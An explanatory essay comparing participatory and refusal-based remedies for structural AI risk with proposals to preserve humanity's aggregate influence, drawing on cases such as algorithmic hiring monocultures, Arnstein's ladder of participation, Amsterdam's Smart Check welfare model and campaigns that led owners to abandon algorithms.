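# Participation and Refusal or Preserving Human Influence: Two Remedies for Structural AI Risk

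## Structural AI risk and two families of remedy

Structural AI risk arises from incentives and interactions among many actors and systems, even when each AI system works as intended and nobody misuses it. AI governance researchers distinguish it from two older categories: accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, in which people use a system for unethical or malicious ends. Their examples of structural harms include nuclear crises that escalate because new technology makes each side's weapons more vulnerable, markets that drift towards monopoly, and the displacement of workers.

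Two families of remedy address risks of this kind. Sociotechnical critics hold that understanding and remedying AI harms requires looking at a system together with the people, institutions and power relations around it. They favour participation by the people a system affects, democratic control, and a right to refuse deployment. Other researchers, many of them in AI safety, fear that humanity as a whole will lose its influence over the economy, the state and culture. They propose measuring and protecting that influence, using AI systems to help people coordinate, and redesigning institutions.

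### Misuse, accident and structure

The distinction goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe (February 2019). They accepted that analysts had described misuse and accidents well, but objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in an often much longer causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. Policy then aims at the same step, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on dangerous technology and punishment for culprits.

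Their example was the European railway network before the First World War. The trains ran as designed, but on one prominent reading of the war's origins, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This helped widen a war that, on the same reading, many of them entered defensively.

The essay also offers a rough test, which is whether changing the behaviour of one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, would reduce the danger. For misuse and accidents it would, often by a lot, but a structural risk would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

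AI affects its surroundings and is affected by them. Better AI tracking of missiles and submarines could make a state doubt that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, which would give it reason to escalate early, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. Competition also shapes how people build AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although early commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

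The Uber crash is an accident with structural causes, so the categories overlap. Commenters on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that harm from negligence also seems to fall between categories, in this case accident and misuse. One of them, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, took "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. His reading is close to the narrow sense of the term, which excludes the Uber crash. The narrow sense is the most useful for comparing remedies because it picks out harms that neither improving the model nor punishing a culprit would prevent.

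### A hiring example

In an invented example of the narrow sense, forty employers in one city each have their own recruiters, who mistakenly reject one suitable applicant in five. If the recruiters' mistakes are independent, about 3 in 10,000 suitable people who apply to five of these employers are rejected by all five. Then a vendor offers screening software that mistakenly rejects only one suitable applicant in ten, and all forty employers buy it. The recruiters who used to look twice at an odd application and let it through lose their jobs. The software halves the error rate, but it gives the same answer for every employer, so 1,000 in 10,000 suitable people are now rejected everywhere they apply.

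No tool is broken, nobody has misused one, and each purchase made sense. One employer can do little about the problem alone. If one of the forty rehires its recruiters, seven in eight applicants will not apply there, and the number shut out falls only from 1,000 to 900.

An algorithmic monoculture exists when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which every company runs one deterministic system with the same criteria and each applicant gets interviews everywhere or nowhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of records from pymetrics, covering 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. Pymetrics is a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Hiring in these records was less uniform than in the extreme case.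 Few applicants were scored by the same model at two employers, though pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten.

To see whether that was more than bad luck, the researchers worked out how often ten different people, one for each position, would all have failed. The real rate was higher at every number of applications they checked. When they ran the same comparison on an earlier experiment, in which economists had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, the results were consistent with independent decisions.

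The effect is much milder than in the invented city. When pymetrics scored 939 of the applicants with 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant passed 52. In a simulation where people applied more widely than they had in reality, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of whether the games predict good work, so it is unclear from these data whether accurate tools would produce the same pattern. They also had no data on whom the employers finally hired.

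In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) challenge the forty-employer calculation. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up jobless whether or not firms share an algorithm. A firm with a vacancy keeps going down its list, so when firms share a ranking, the runner-up at one is the best remaining candidate at the next. If two firms have one vacancy each and there are three candidates, one candidate always misses out. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out, with or without a shared algorithm. The forty-employer figures look so bad because they assume a fixed pass mark, which means that more people are hired when firms' judgements vary. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single shared algorithm might make discrimination easier to detect and remove.

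The objection succeeds against any forecast that shared screening will, by itself, raise unemployment. It does not refute a smaller complaint, made by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman and summarised in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), that shutting the same people out across a whole market is unfair to them even if overall accuracy is high. Hedden and Raghavan also modelled hiring as wholly algorithmic, with no recruiters, so their result does not bear on what the city lost when the people who could make exceptions left.

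### Where the two families come from

The best-known sociotechnical critique of AI comes from research on fairness, where computer scientists had defined fairness mathematically and built models to satisfy those definitions. Selbst, boyd and colleagues, several of whom worked in the field, argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that this method rests on an "abstraction error". In computing, to abstract is to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. But fairness, they argued, is a property of social and legal systems such as employment or criminal justice, and a model is only one part of these. For example, a vendor may guarantee that a risk score for defendants keeps racial disparity below some figure at given thresholds. If judges follow the score only some of the time, or depart from it more for one group than another, the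 guarantee no longer holds for the decisions defendants receive.

The pymetrics records are a later example of how much the choice of boundary matters. American regulators check whether any group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. No racial group fell below that threshold when all the vendor's applications were pooled. But when Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, about one in ten of the positions with enough data showed a statistically significant shortfall for Black applicants.

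Selbst and colleagues named five traps that follow from the error. A designer may leave the surrounding people out of the model (the framing trap), carry a tool into a setting it does not fit (portability), reduce a contested idea to a formula (formalism), overlook how a tool changes the behaviour of the people who use it (the ripple effect), or fail to consider that the best answer may involve no technology at all (solutionism). Someone who starts from the technology and works outwards never asks whether to build it, which is the first question in an argument for refusal.

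Their paper proposed reforming a research field and drew on older work in science and technology studies, the social study of how people make and use technology. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace the demand for participation mostly to Scandinavian researchers of the 1970s and 1980s who wanted "workplace democracy", meaning more control for workers over wages and the allocation of tasks, and to a British school that treated workers, machines and their environment as one system for people to manage together. Refusal appears as a political aim in the writings of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a research group critical of the AI industry. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one of DAIR's texts with one by a group that fears human extinction and one by an investor who wants faster development. They found the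 view that saying no to a harmful system is valid and even visionary only in DAIR's text. One text per camp is weak evidence for conclusions about whole movements, but the contrast is clear enough in the texts they chose.

The influence-preserving programme grew out of AI safety, a field that had mostly studied the risk of a single powerful system with the wrong goals. The further reading in *Gradual disempowerment*, a briefing from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes Paul Christiano's essay on what failure might look like, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's taxonomy of society-wide risks, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's work on risks that accumulate. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and co-authors gave the programme its central hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their labour and judgement. The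 accompanying proposals include metrics of human and AI influence, legal requirements for human oversight, and AI delegates, systems that negotiate, vote or argue on behalf of a person or group. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are and which measures would help.

The invented city illustrates on a small scale what worries this second group. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview from the American research organisation RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux remarks that each choice to hand a decision to AI might make perfect sense, but that thousands or millions of these choices add up to a situation where "no human is really deciding anything". Sociotechnical critics would ask about the people the city shut out.

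### What the debate is about

Debate over these remedies conflates three questions: who should decide about an AI system, what a remedy should protect, and whether it has to work at the level of a city, a country or the world. An answer to one does not settle the others. A person might want job applicants to have a vote on the screening software, think a remedy should protect a fair chance of a job, and believe only national law could achieve either. Another might care most about keeping human judgement in the labour market as a whole and be content to leave the details to experts.

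A remedy often runs into trouble because of the level at which it is applied. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, provides for bias audits of hiring algorithms, but research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that it had limited effect because employers had discretion over whether it covered them. National governments can bind every firm in a market through legislatures, agencies and courts, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that regulators tend to lack money and expertise. They also point out that there is no overarching legitimate authority to impose even an ideal scheme on countries.

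*Participation* is the involvement of affected people in decisions about an AI system, from consultation to binding decision power. Birhane and colleagues add that people must at least know they are participating, so someone whose posts end up in training data without their knowledge has not participated. They also warn against treating participation as a substitute for legitimate democratic government. *Refusal* is a decision by workers, communities, public bodies or developers not to build, supply, buy, host or use an AI system. In the invented city, employers, including city hall, could refuse to buy the software, and the vendor's engineers could refuse to write it.

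*Aggregate human influence* is the combined influence of all humans over large societal systems such as the economy or the state. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes between a few actors gaining power while almost everyone else loses it and every actor losing power at once. A measure of aggregate influence can miss the first case, because a ruler with obedient machines might keep the total high while nearly everyone else had no influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong human influence, but acknowledges that the number does not show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest.

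A decision has *legitimacy* if it has a claim to be accepted by the people it binds, including those who disagree with it. A correct decision can still lack legitimacy. A rejected applicant, for example, may agree that the software is accurate but deny that anyone had the right to let it decide her prospects across a whole city. *Scale* is the size of the group, territory or market that a remedy must cover to do any good.

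The two families of remedy could support each other or conflict. Many local decisions, including refusals, might add up to the human influence that safety researchers want to keep, or protecting that influence might give local people something real to decide. But safeguarding humanity's total influence might require authorities or AI delegates that could override a town's refusal, or each refusal might only move the work to someone less scrupulous.

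## The case for participation with real decision power

Advocates of participation argue that people affected by an AI system know about harms its designers miss, that those people have a right to a say, and that sharing power with them changes which systems get built. Many add that participants must be able to make some decisions, not just give their views.

One argument for participation, older than AI, is that the people affected by a decision know things that planners do not. In the late 1960s, planners in Denver saw that shopkeepers in a poor neighbourhood overcharged, and assumed that residents needed consumer education. The planners did not know that the same shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare or salary cheque. After residents explained this, the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood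 instead.

The story comes from Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an essay on American anti-poverty programmes that writers on AI participation still use as a standard. In another of her examples, survey after survey in poor neighbourhoods found that mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein thought they had asked for something small because they might get it, and that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. People who answer questions about a plan have much less influence than people who help draw up the options.

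People have a right to a say in AI whether or not their advice is good. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, base this right on domination, which in political philosophy means living at the mercy of someone else's will. A kind dictator still dominates, because nothing guarantees that the kindness will last. A developer who invites people to comment, but can drop or ignore them at any time, has a milder form of the same power. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that the case for participation in AI is too weak to justify its burdens. Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that people can no longer opt out of AI in medicine, finance and the courts.

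### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. She defined participation as a redistribution of power and ranked it on a ladder of eight rungs by how much power citizens had to determine the result.

She did not count the bottom two rungs as participation. In *manipulation*, officials put residents on committees to win their support. In *therapy*, they treat powerlessness as a fault in the residents and try to cure it. For example, a father in Pennsylvania complained to his local anti-poverty agency after a hospital doctor sent his sick baby home and the baby died. The agency's board invited him to its child-care sessions for parents instead of investigating the hospital.

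The next three rungs are *informing*, *consultation* and *placation*, which Arnstein called tokenism. Under placation, residents may sit on boards and give advice, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs. In a *partnership* they negotiate with officials under rules that neither side can change alone. With *delegated power* they hold most of the seats or a veto, and with *citizen control* they run the programme.

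Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, had not helped to write the city's Model Cities proposal. At a meeting about it, officials asked for a show of hands for and against a health clinic and offered this as proof of participation. After many such exercises, residents demanded control and won most of it. The Hill neighbourhood got its own corporation, eleven of the 21 seats on the board, and $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant to hire staff and consultants. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's application and then rewrote its section on participation. The city adopted their version word for word, which gave them five of eleven seats and more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation. No plan could go to the city council until the two sides had settled their differences.

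Such results were rare. Arnstein found significant power-sharing in about 15 of the first 75 cities in the programme, and in all but one of the 15, angry residents had forced the city to share power. Even in these cities, the city council kept a final veto under federal law.

Denver's credit institutions came out of consultation alone, which Arnstein considered a sham. People without power can evidently change a plan if the planners listen, but they have no recourse if the planners do not. Arnstein also took seriously the arguments against community control, including higher costs, fragmented public services and the risk that new neighbourhood leaders would exploit the poor as the old ones had.

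### Unions and the origins of participatory design

In Scandinavia, participants already had power through their unions. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided at its 1970 annual meeting to start its own project on computers at work. According to the history *Designing Democracy*, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard and Olav Terje Bergo then worked with the union to examine planning, control and data processing in companies from the employees' side. Unions and employers later made agreements on the use of computer systems. Teaching slides from the University of Oslo (2022) trace the section on participation in Norway's Working Environment Act to those agreements.

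UTOPIA, the best-known of the later projects, began in 1981 on the initiative of the Nordic graphic workers' unions, according to Bødker, Ehn and colleagues in *Co-operative Design* (2000). Designers and graphic workers used role play and rough mock-ups to explore what the work might be like with new technology. They produced a working system called TIPS. Several newspapers tested it, and a company that developed image-processing systems eventually bought it, as *Bringing Design to Software* records.

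In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that the unions made this participation binding because their authority did not come from the employer. When North American designers took up the approach, they turned a political project into a design method and left the unions out.

Unions could also reach beyond one workplace. If an agreement or a law covers every employer in a country, none of them loses business to a domestic rival by complying, which helps against structural risks that no single firm can fix. But unions had leverage because employers needed their members' work. People who apply for welfare have no such leverage, and workers would have less of it if AI could replace them.

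### What participation in AI design has achieved

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed count of participatory practice in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. They searched computing conferences and the digital library of a large computing society and found 80 papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods. They coded each paper for why people took part, who they were, what they could influence and how, and then interviewed 12 of the authors.

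All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only eight let them influence the model itself, such as which features it used or where to set the decision threshold, and only eight involved them in setting the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 cases. Of the 68 projects that used methods such as surveys, interviews and role play to find out what people wanted, 57 did so just once. Three kept community members involved throughout.

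No project in the sample let participants rule out AI altogether. This is partly a result of how the search was done, since a group that rejected AI at the start would have had no AI system for a paper to describe. The sample also includes only published research, so we can learn little from it about unpublished work by companies and governments.

The interviewees mostly wanted to share more power than they did. They blamed company targets, short university terms, pressure to publish and laws on who may take part. One admitted often using "participatory" to mean two hours of involvement. To save time, many teams used stand-ins, such as teachers playing the part of children, or company employees with backgrounds similar to those of the people they replaced. Some teams asked people to train a model that would then vote in their place, an early and simple kind of AI delegate. One researcher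 who tried this for allocating resources found that many people's priorities had changed by the end of the training. Some at first considered only what was available near them, then began to wonder about poverty and income elsewhere. A delegate trained on their early answers would have voted according to priorities they no longer had.

Pandey and Saxena, writing three years later, still treat this survey as the most comprehensive. They add 2024 and 2025 studies of public agencies in which existing power relations shaped a system before anyone consulted the public. In one, a public-sector director said sharing power "feels a little foreign".

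Critics call consultation *participation-washing* when it makes a decision look democratic while the organisation keeps the decision and the benefits to itself. Delgado and colleagues conclude that some participation may be worse than none, because a token process can displace a real one.

### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena describe a "legibility trap", in which institutions record only the public input that fits their categories and so filter out demands not to deploy. Participation-washing suggests bad faith, but this explanation does not require it.

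A public agency has to account for its conduct, which it does with records such as attendance counts, coded feedback and compliance reports. Officials settle the categories for these records before they consult the public, in procurement documents, ethics templates and reporting forms. They can record a worry about data security, which may then lead to a change, but an objection to the whole system fits no category, so they leave it out or record it as something milder. The agency can still truthfully report that it consulted people. More careful record-keeping would not help, because the categories would stay the same. The idea of legibility comes from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify the societies they govern in order to administer them.

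To test this, Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents, eight from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania and seven each from Detroit and Oakland. They looked at whether members of the public spoke in their own words, what officials called the public's contributions, how officials justified decisions, and where in the document the public appeared. They also looked for claims communities had made elsewhere that were missing from the official documents.

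In 2016, Allegheny County began scoring families for the risk of child maltreatment whenever someone called its child-welfare hotline. In a 2019 document, the county wrote that community engagement "has been a priority" and reported six meetings devoted to the project. The outsiders who took part included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but no document shows that the families did. In a separate study, affected families had objected that such scores treat poverty as a sign of bad parenting, but the county's documents never mention this as something to consider. Ethics reviewers for the county asked whether the score was accurate, and found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate one available.

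Detroit's police department signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval, and used the technology in Project Green Light, a surveillance camera scheme. Residents did get to speak later. When the council debated the contract in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told it that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. A councilman who voted for the contract replied, in effect, that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena see a trap in this exchange because it reduced a claim about racial injustice to one preference about public safety to be weighed against another. The council extended the contract. Petty later described herself as "beyond exhausted", and Pandey and Saxena argue that speaking for years without getting a real answer is itself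 a harm, whatever happens to the technology.

Oakland came closest to giving participants real decision power. After a campaign against a surveillance centre at its port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers in 2016, and later passed an ordinance on surveillance equipment. The ordinance requires the commission to review any such technology before a department acquires it. The council may approve it only after considering the commission's advice and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs.

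Pandey and Saxena identify four features that set Oakland apart:

- The power to say no was in the law before any particular proposal arrived.
- The reviewing body was independent of the police.
- The burden of proof lay with the department that wanted the technology.
- The department had to account for its use every year.

Residents won all of this by organising politically, much as the Philadelphia residents had. But the council only has to consider the commission's advice, so the power to refuse a purchase still belongs to elected politicians. By Arnstein's definitions, the commissioners are still on the placation rung. Pandey and Saxena do not describe any purchase that the commission prevented.

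The commission then ran into the same problem. In 2021 the advocacy group Secure Justice sued, alleging that the police and the city attorney had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. The commission had no full-time staff to pursue the documents.

Emergency exceptions also let police avoid oversight. Detroit's 2021 ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology, but the police may continue or expand surveillance without council approval in "exigent circumstances". The police decide what counts as exigent, and the approval process moves into closed session. Oakland's ordinance had an exigent-circumstances clause too, and its organisers saw at once that the police could use it to get round the rules. Pandey and Saxena analyse only Detroit's clause and give no example of Oakland's police using theirs.

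A study of documents can show what officials wrote down, but not what they heard or why they acted. The lead author of Allegheny's report on developing its score also co-wrote the study in which families objected, so at least one person close to the project knew of the objection, whether or not the county's documents record it. The quotations from the Detroit debate come from a radio station's news report, so a journalist had already selected them. Pandey and Saxena say they included a community-produced document for each case, but their list has none for Allegheny. They chose three U.S. cases for contrast and resolved coding disagreements by discussion, without measuring how often they agreed. The filtering is plausible and well illustrated, but three cases cannot show how common it is.

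### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam provided a test in more favourable conditions. The city consulted widely and gave journalists its code and results. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. The model would choose which welfare applications to investigate, a job caseworkers did by hand. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, and the city hoped to investigate fewer people while catching more errors. It also knew the dangers. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Smart Check calculated a risk score from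 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age.

In autumn 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The members distrusted it from the start. Their comments led the developers to cut the number of variables and to exclude some that could introduce bias, including age. Two more meetings did not persuade them. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It added that the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the pilot, and Paul de Koning, who managed it, later said there had been "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system.

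The developers had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They first ran it on about a year of recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports shows in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that the bias ran the other way by a different measure. When the model flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong 39.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a non-Dutch applicant. The city used the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was reasonable, but it was a value judgment, and city councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, when it was nearly ready to launch.

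To correct the bias, the developers weighted past cases differently in training depending on whether the applicant had a Western nationality. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model also looked 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than the old process and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised, but has no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

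The comparison with caseworkers is less certain than it looks. The joint article says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports' account of its methods says the model replaced caseworkers completely, which would have left the city without a direct comparison. The journalists also relied on totals that the city calculated for them, because privacy law barred them from seeing individual records, and the city could not reproduce all of its own earlier figures.

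De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias, and that some parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

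Twenty months earlier, the Participation Council had asked for the project to be stopped, partly because it feared discrimination. The pilot's results and the prospect of criticism from other politicians ended the project, not the council's letter. If the results had been good, nothing in the process would have required the city to answer the argument about fundamental rights. A notice about *Slimme Check* (2024), an Openresearch.amsterdam article on the project, credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm" but does not mention that it wanted the project stopped. The notice is a good example of what Pandey and Saxena describe, though they did not study Amsterdam.

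A veto in March 2022 would have saved money and spared applicants the pilot, but it would also have kept a biased system in place. While testing the model, the city also checked its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Amsterdam has gone back to those caseworkers, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that this too is a decision to use a biased process. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old system discriminates, but says the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lag behind the cost of living and with the distrust applicants face.

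### Enforceable power and its limits

Amsterdam acted like the kind ruler Maas and Moreno Inglés describe. It chose to listen, to remove variables and to stop when the results were bad. Maas and Moreno Inglés want to give participation "teeth", so that it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the people who build or buy a system. The law would require developers to work with an independent person or body, trained in involving the public, who would suggest whom to include and check what became of their input. Developers would have to disclose what people said and how they used it, and participants could contest the developers' response. The European Union's AI Act falls well short of this. Its recitals ask for stakeholders to be involved "when relevant", or say that organisations using a high-risk system "could" involve them.

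They also argue that a say in design means little while a few companies own the computing power and data. Their alternatives include online platforms that workers own as co-operatives, and public ownership at the smallest workable level, from local to global. They admit that nobody has a clear roadmap.

In Arnstein's early example, poor farmers in ten Alabama counties owned a marketing co-operative and elected its board. Its membership grew to 1,150 in the first year, but it depended on federal grants of about $1 million, and local opponents used force to stop its trucks. A co-operative would need far more capital to train a large AI model, and it is also unclear whether participation can work at all at the scale of general-purpose models.

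Pandey and Saxena reply that institutions can absorb legal duties as well. Someone has to verify that consultation took place, and verification needs records, which bring back the old categories. This is a serious problem for Maas and Moreno Inglés's proposal, which relies heavily on disclosure and checking, but much less of a problem for a power to decide, because a refusal is easy to record if the law provides for it. Pandey and Saxena's own recommendations include a binding no.

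Detroit and Oakland show how officials can weaken even that power by controlling information and what counts as an emergency. Money also matters. Philadelphia's residents could pay their own organisers and planners, while Oakland's nine volunteers had to rely on the departments they were reviewing. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when residents answered to an organised community and could hire and fire their own experts.

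The people who take part in planning may not represent everyone affected. Residents who joined Model Cities planning reportedly tended to come from the upwardly mobile working class and were unlikely to speak for the unemployed, the young or the very poor. Amsterdam's Participation Council had 15 members in a city with about 35,000 welfare recipients. An advisory group that misjudges what people want can do limited harm, because officials can ignore it. If the group could stop a project, the people it spoke for would need a way to choose and remove its members.

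## The case for refusing to build, buy or host AI systems

Advocates of refusal argue that improving an AI system does not remove every harm it causes, so the people it affects need a way to stop it. A more accurate facial recognition system, for example, makes fewer false matches but also makes it easier to follow someone across a city.

People can withhold data from AI systems. When Amazon introduced AI cameras to monitor workers, some drivers covered the cameras with stickers, as *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) recounts. Workers can also withhold labour by striking or declining to write software. A hospital or police force can decline to buy a system, and a town can deny a data centre land, water or electricity. Developers can decline to release a product, or can withdraw one, as the Korean start-up ScatterLab did when it disabled its chatbot Lee-Luda.

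Their leverage varies enormously. A driver can block one camera with a sticker, while a council that denies a building permit may stop a project worth billions of dollars. But the council has no say over what the same company builds in the next county.

### Consent and the power to say no

In medicine, informed consent means that a doctor explains a procedure and the patient gives permission. In *Informed Refusal* (2016), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin drew on indigenous traditions of refusal to analyse cases where research subjects refused to take part in new biotechnologies. Benjamin thought individual choice was too narrow a foundation for bioethics, and wanted people to treat refusal as a claim about justice as well as a private decision.

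The *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (2019), a declaration by a group of scholars, rejects harmful uses of data and exploitative research, and pairs its refusals with commitments to alternatives. Jonathan Zong and Nathan Matias, in *Data Refusal from Below* (2024), write from the standpoint of the people who refuse. They compare acts of refusal by autonomy, time, power and cost. They ask, for instance, whether people are reacting to a past harm or preventing a future one.

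The main claim of this literature is that a process that cannot end in "no" does not obtain consent, because nobody can give permission they were unable to withhold. If an agency will deploy a system whatever residents say, it cannot cite their praise as permission, since protest would have had the same effect. Pandey and Saxena think such consultation is especially damaging where the state mainly watches or disciplines people, as with families whose poverty raises their risk score. Consultation then makes the harm look like something the families agreed to.

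The companies that build large general-purpose models have their own participatory processes. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) reviews several. In the most common one, contractors compare pairs of answers, and the company trains the model to produce the kind the contractors prefer. In another, Anthropic polled about 1,000 American adults on the rules its model should follow. Participants in these exercises had little say over whether anyone developed the model at all.

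The claim about consent does not deny that consultation without a veto can improve a plan, as it did in Denver. It also leaves open who should hold the veto. A patient who refuses an operation mostly affects herself, but a data centre is either built or not built for all its neighbours, even when they disagree. If every resident could block it, one objector would decide for the whole town. Advocates of refusal therefore need a rule for collective decisions, which the medical analogy does not supply.

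### Campaigns to abandon algorithms

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States. They found cases by searching three AI incident databases, research articles and the web, and by asking experts. They built a timeline of each campaign from news stories, court documents and other public material. In 24 of the 40 cases, someone with authority over the system had abandoned it.

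That is not a success rate, because the researchers chose cases that had left enough of a public record and stopped adding them when new ones raised no new themes. They also counted a product as abandoned even if only one customer had dropped it. PredPol, predictive policing software that dozens of American police departments used, therefore counts as abandoned.

They divided the campaigns into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or not happen at all:

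- **Discovery.** The public learns that a system exists or does harm. Pittsburgh had tried out a predictive policing algorithm for over a year before a public report revealed it.
- **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
- **Dissemination.** They publicise it. Oregon had been piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment for four years, and decided to stop two weeks after a story by the Associated Press.
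- **Dialogue.** The owner responds, often by attacking the evidence. An executive at the US National Eating Disorders Association accused a user of lying about harmful advice from its chatbot, Tessa, and later retracted the accusation.
- **Decision.** The owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or abandons it, or a court or legislature ends it.
- **Death.** The owner stops using the system and deals with the consequences, or fails to. British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and issued new ones, but most owners never went back over past decisions.

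Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems. The people affected had no power to decide, so they usually had to embarrass or persuade someone who did. Courts could force an unwilling owner to stop, but that took years. In Idaho, lawyers for people receiving home care spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement.

In Arkansas, a new algorithm cut the hours of home care that the state provided to many people with chronic disabilities. No official could explain why one beneficiary's hours had fallen, and the beneficiary wrote to ask the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessors. It stayed in use for another three years, until a state court invalidated it.

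Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used to make decisions about other people. Chatbot users know the chatbot exists and can publish its output, but someone flagged by a police algorithm may never find out. Chatbots were also easier to remove because no other part of an organisation depended on them.

An earlier count, *Automating Public Services* (2022) by Joanna Redden and co-authors, found 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. Neither study gives the share of all public systems that are paused or cancelled, but together they show that officials can back out even after deployment.

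Removing a product from the market is harder. The relevant laws that Johnson and colleagues identified all banned the use of a technology, not its development. A month after the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol, the company changed its name to Geolitica. The company that makes ShotSpotter, another law enforcement product, acquired some of Geolitica's technology in 2023 and kept versions of the policing algorithm running.

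### Opposition to data centres

In the United States, refusal now happens on a much larger scale in disputes over data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. Most of the national figures come from Data Center Watch, a research firm that sells reports on the political risks of such projects.

Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered two years of opposition and counted 142 activist groups. Its *Q2 2025 UPDATE* put the value of projects blocked or delayed in that quarter alone at $98 billion, and its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gave a total of at least $156 billion for 2025. *Q1 2026* (2026) reported at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in three months. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months, according to Fortune (2026).

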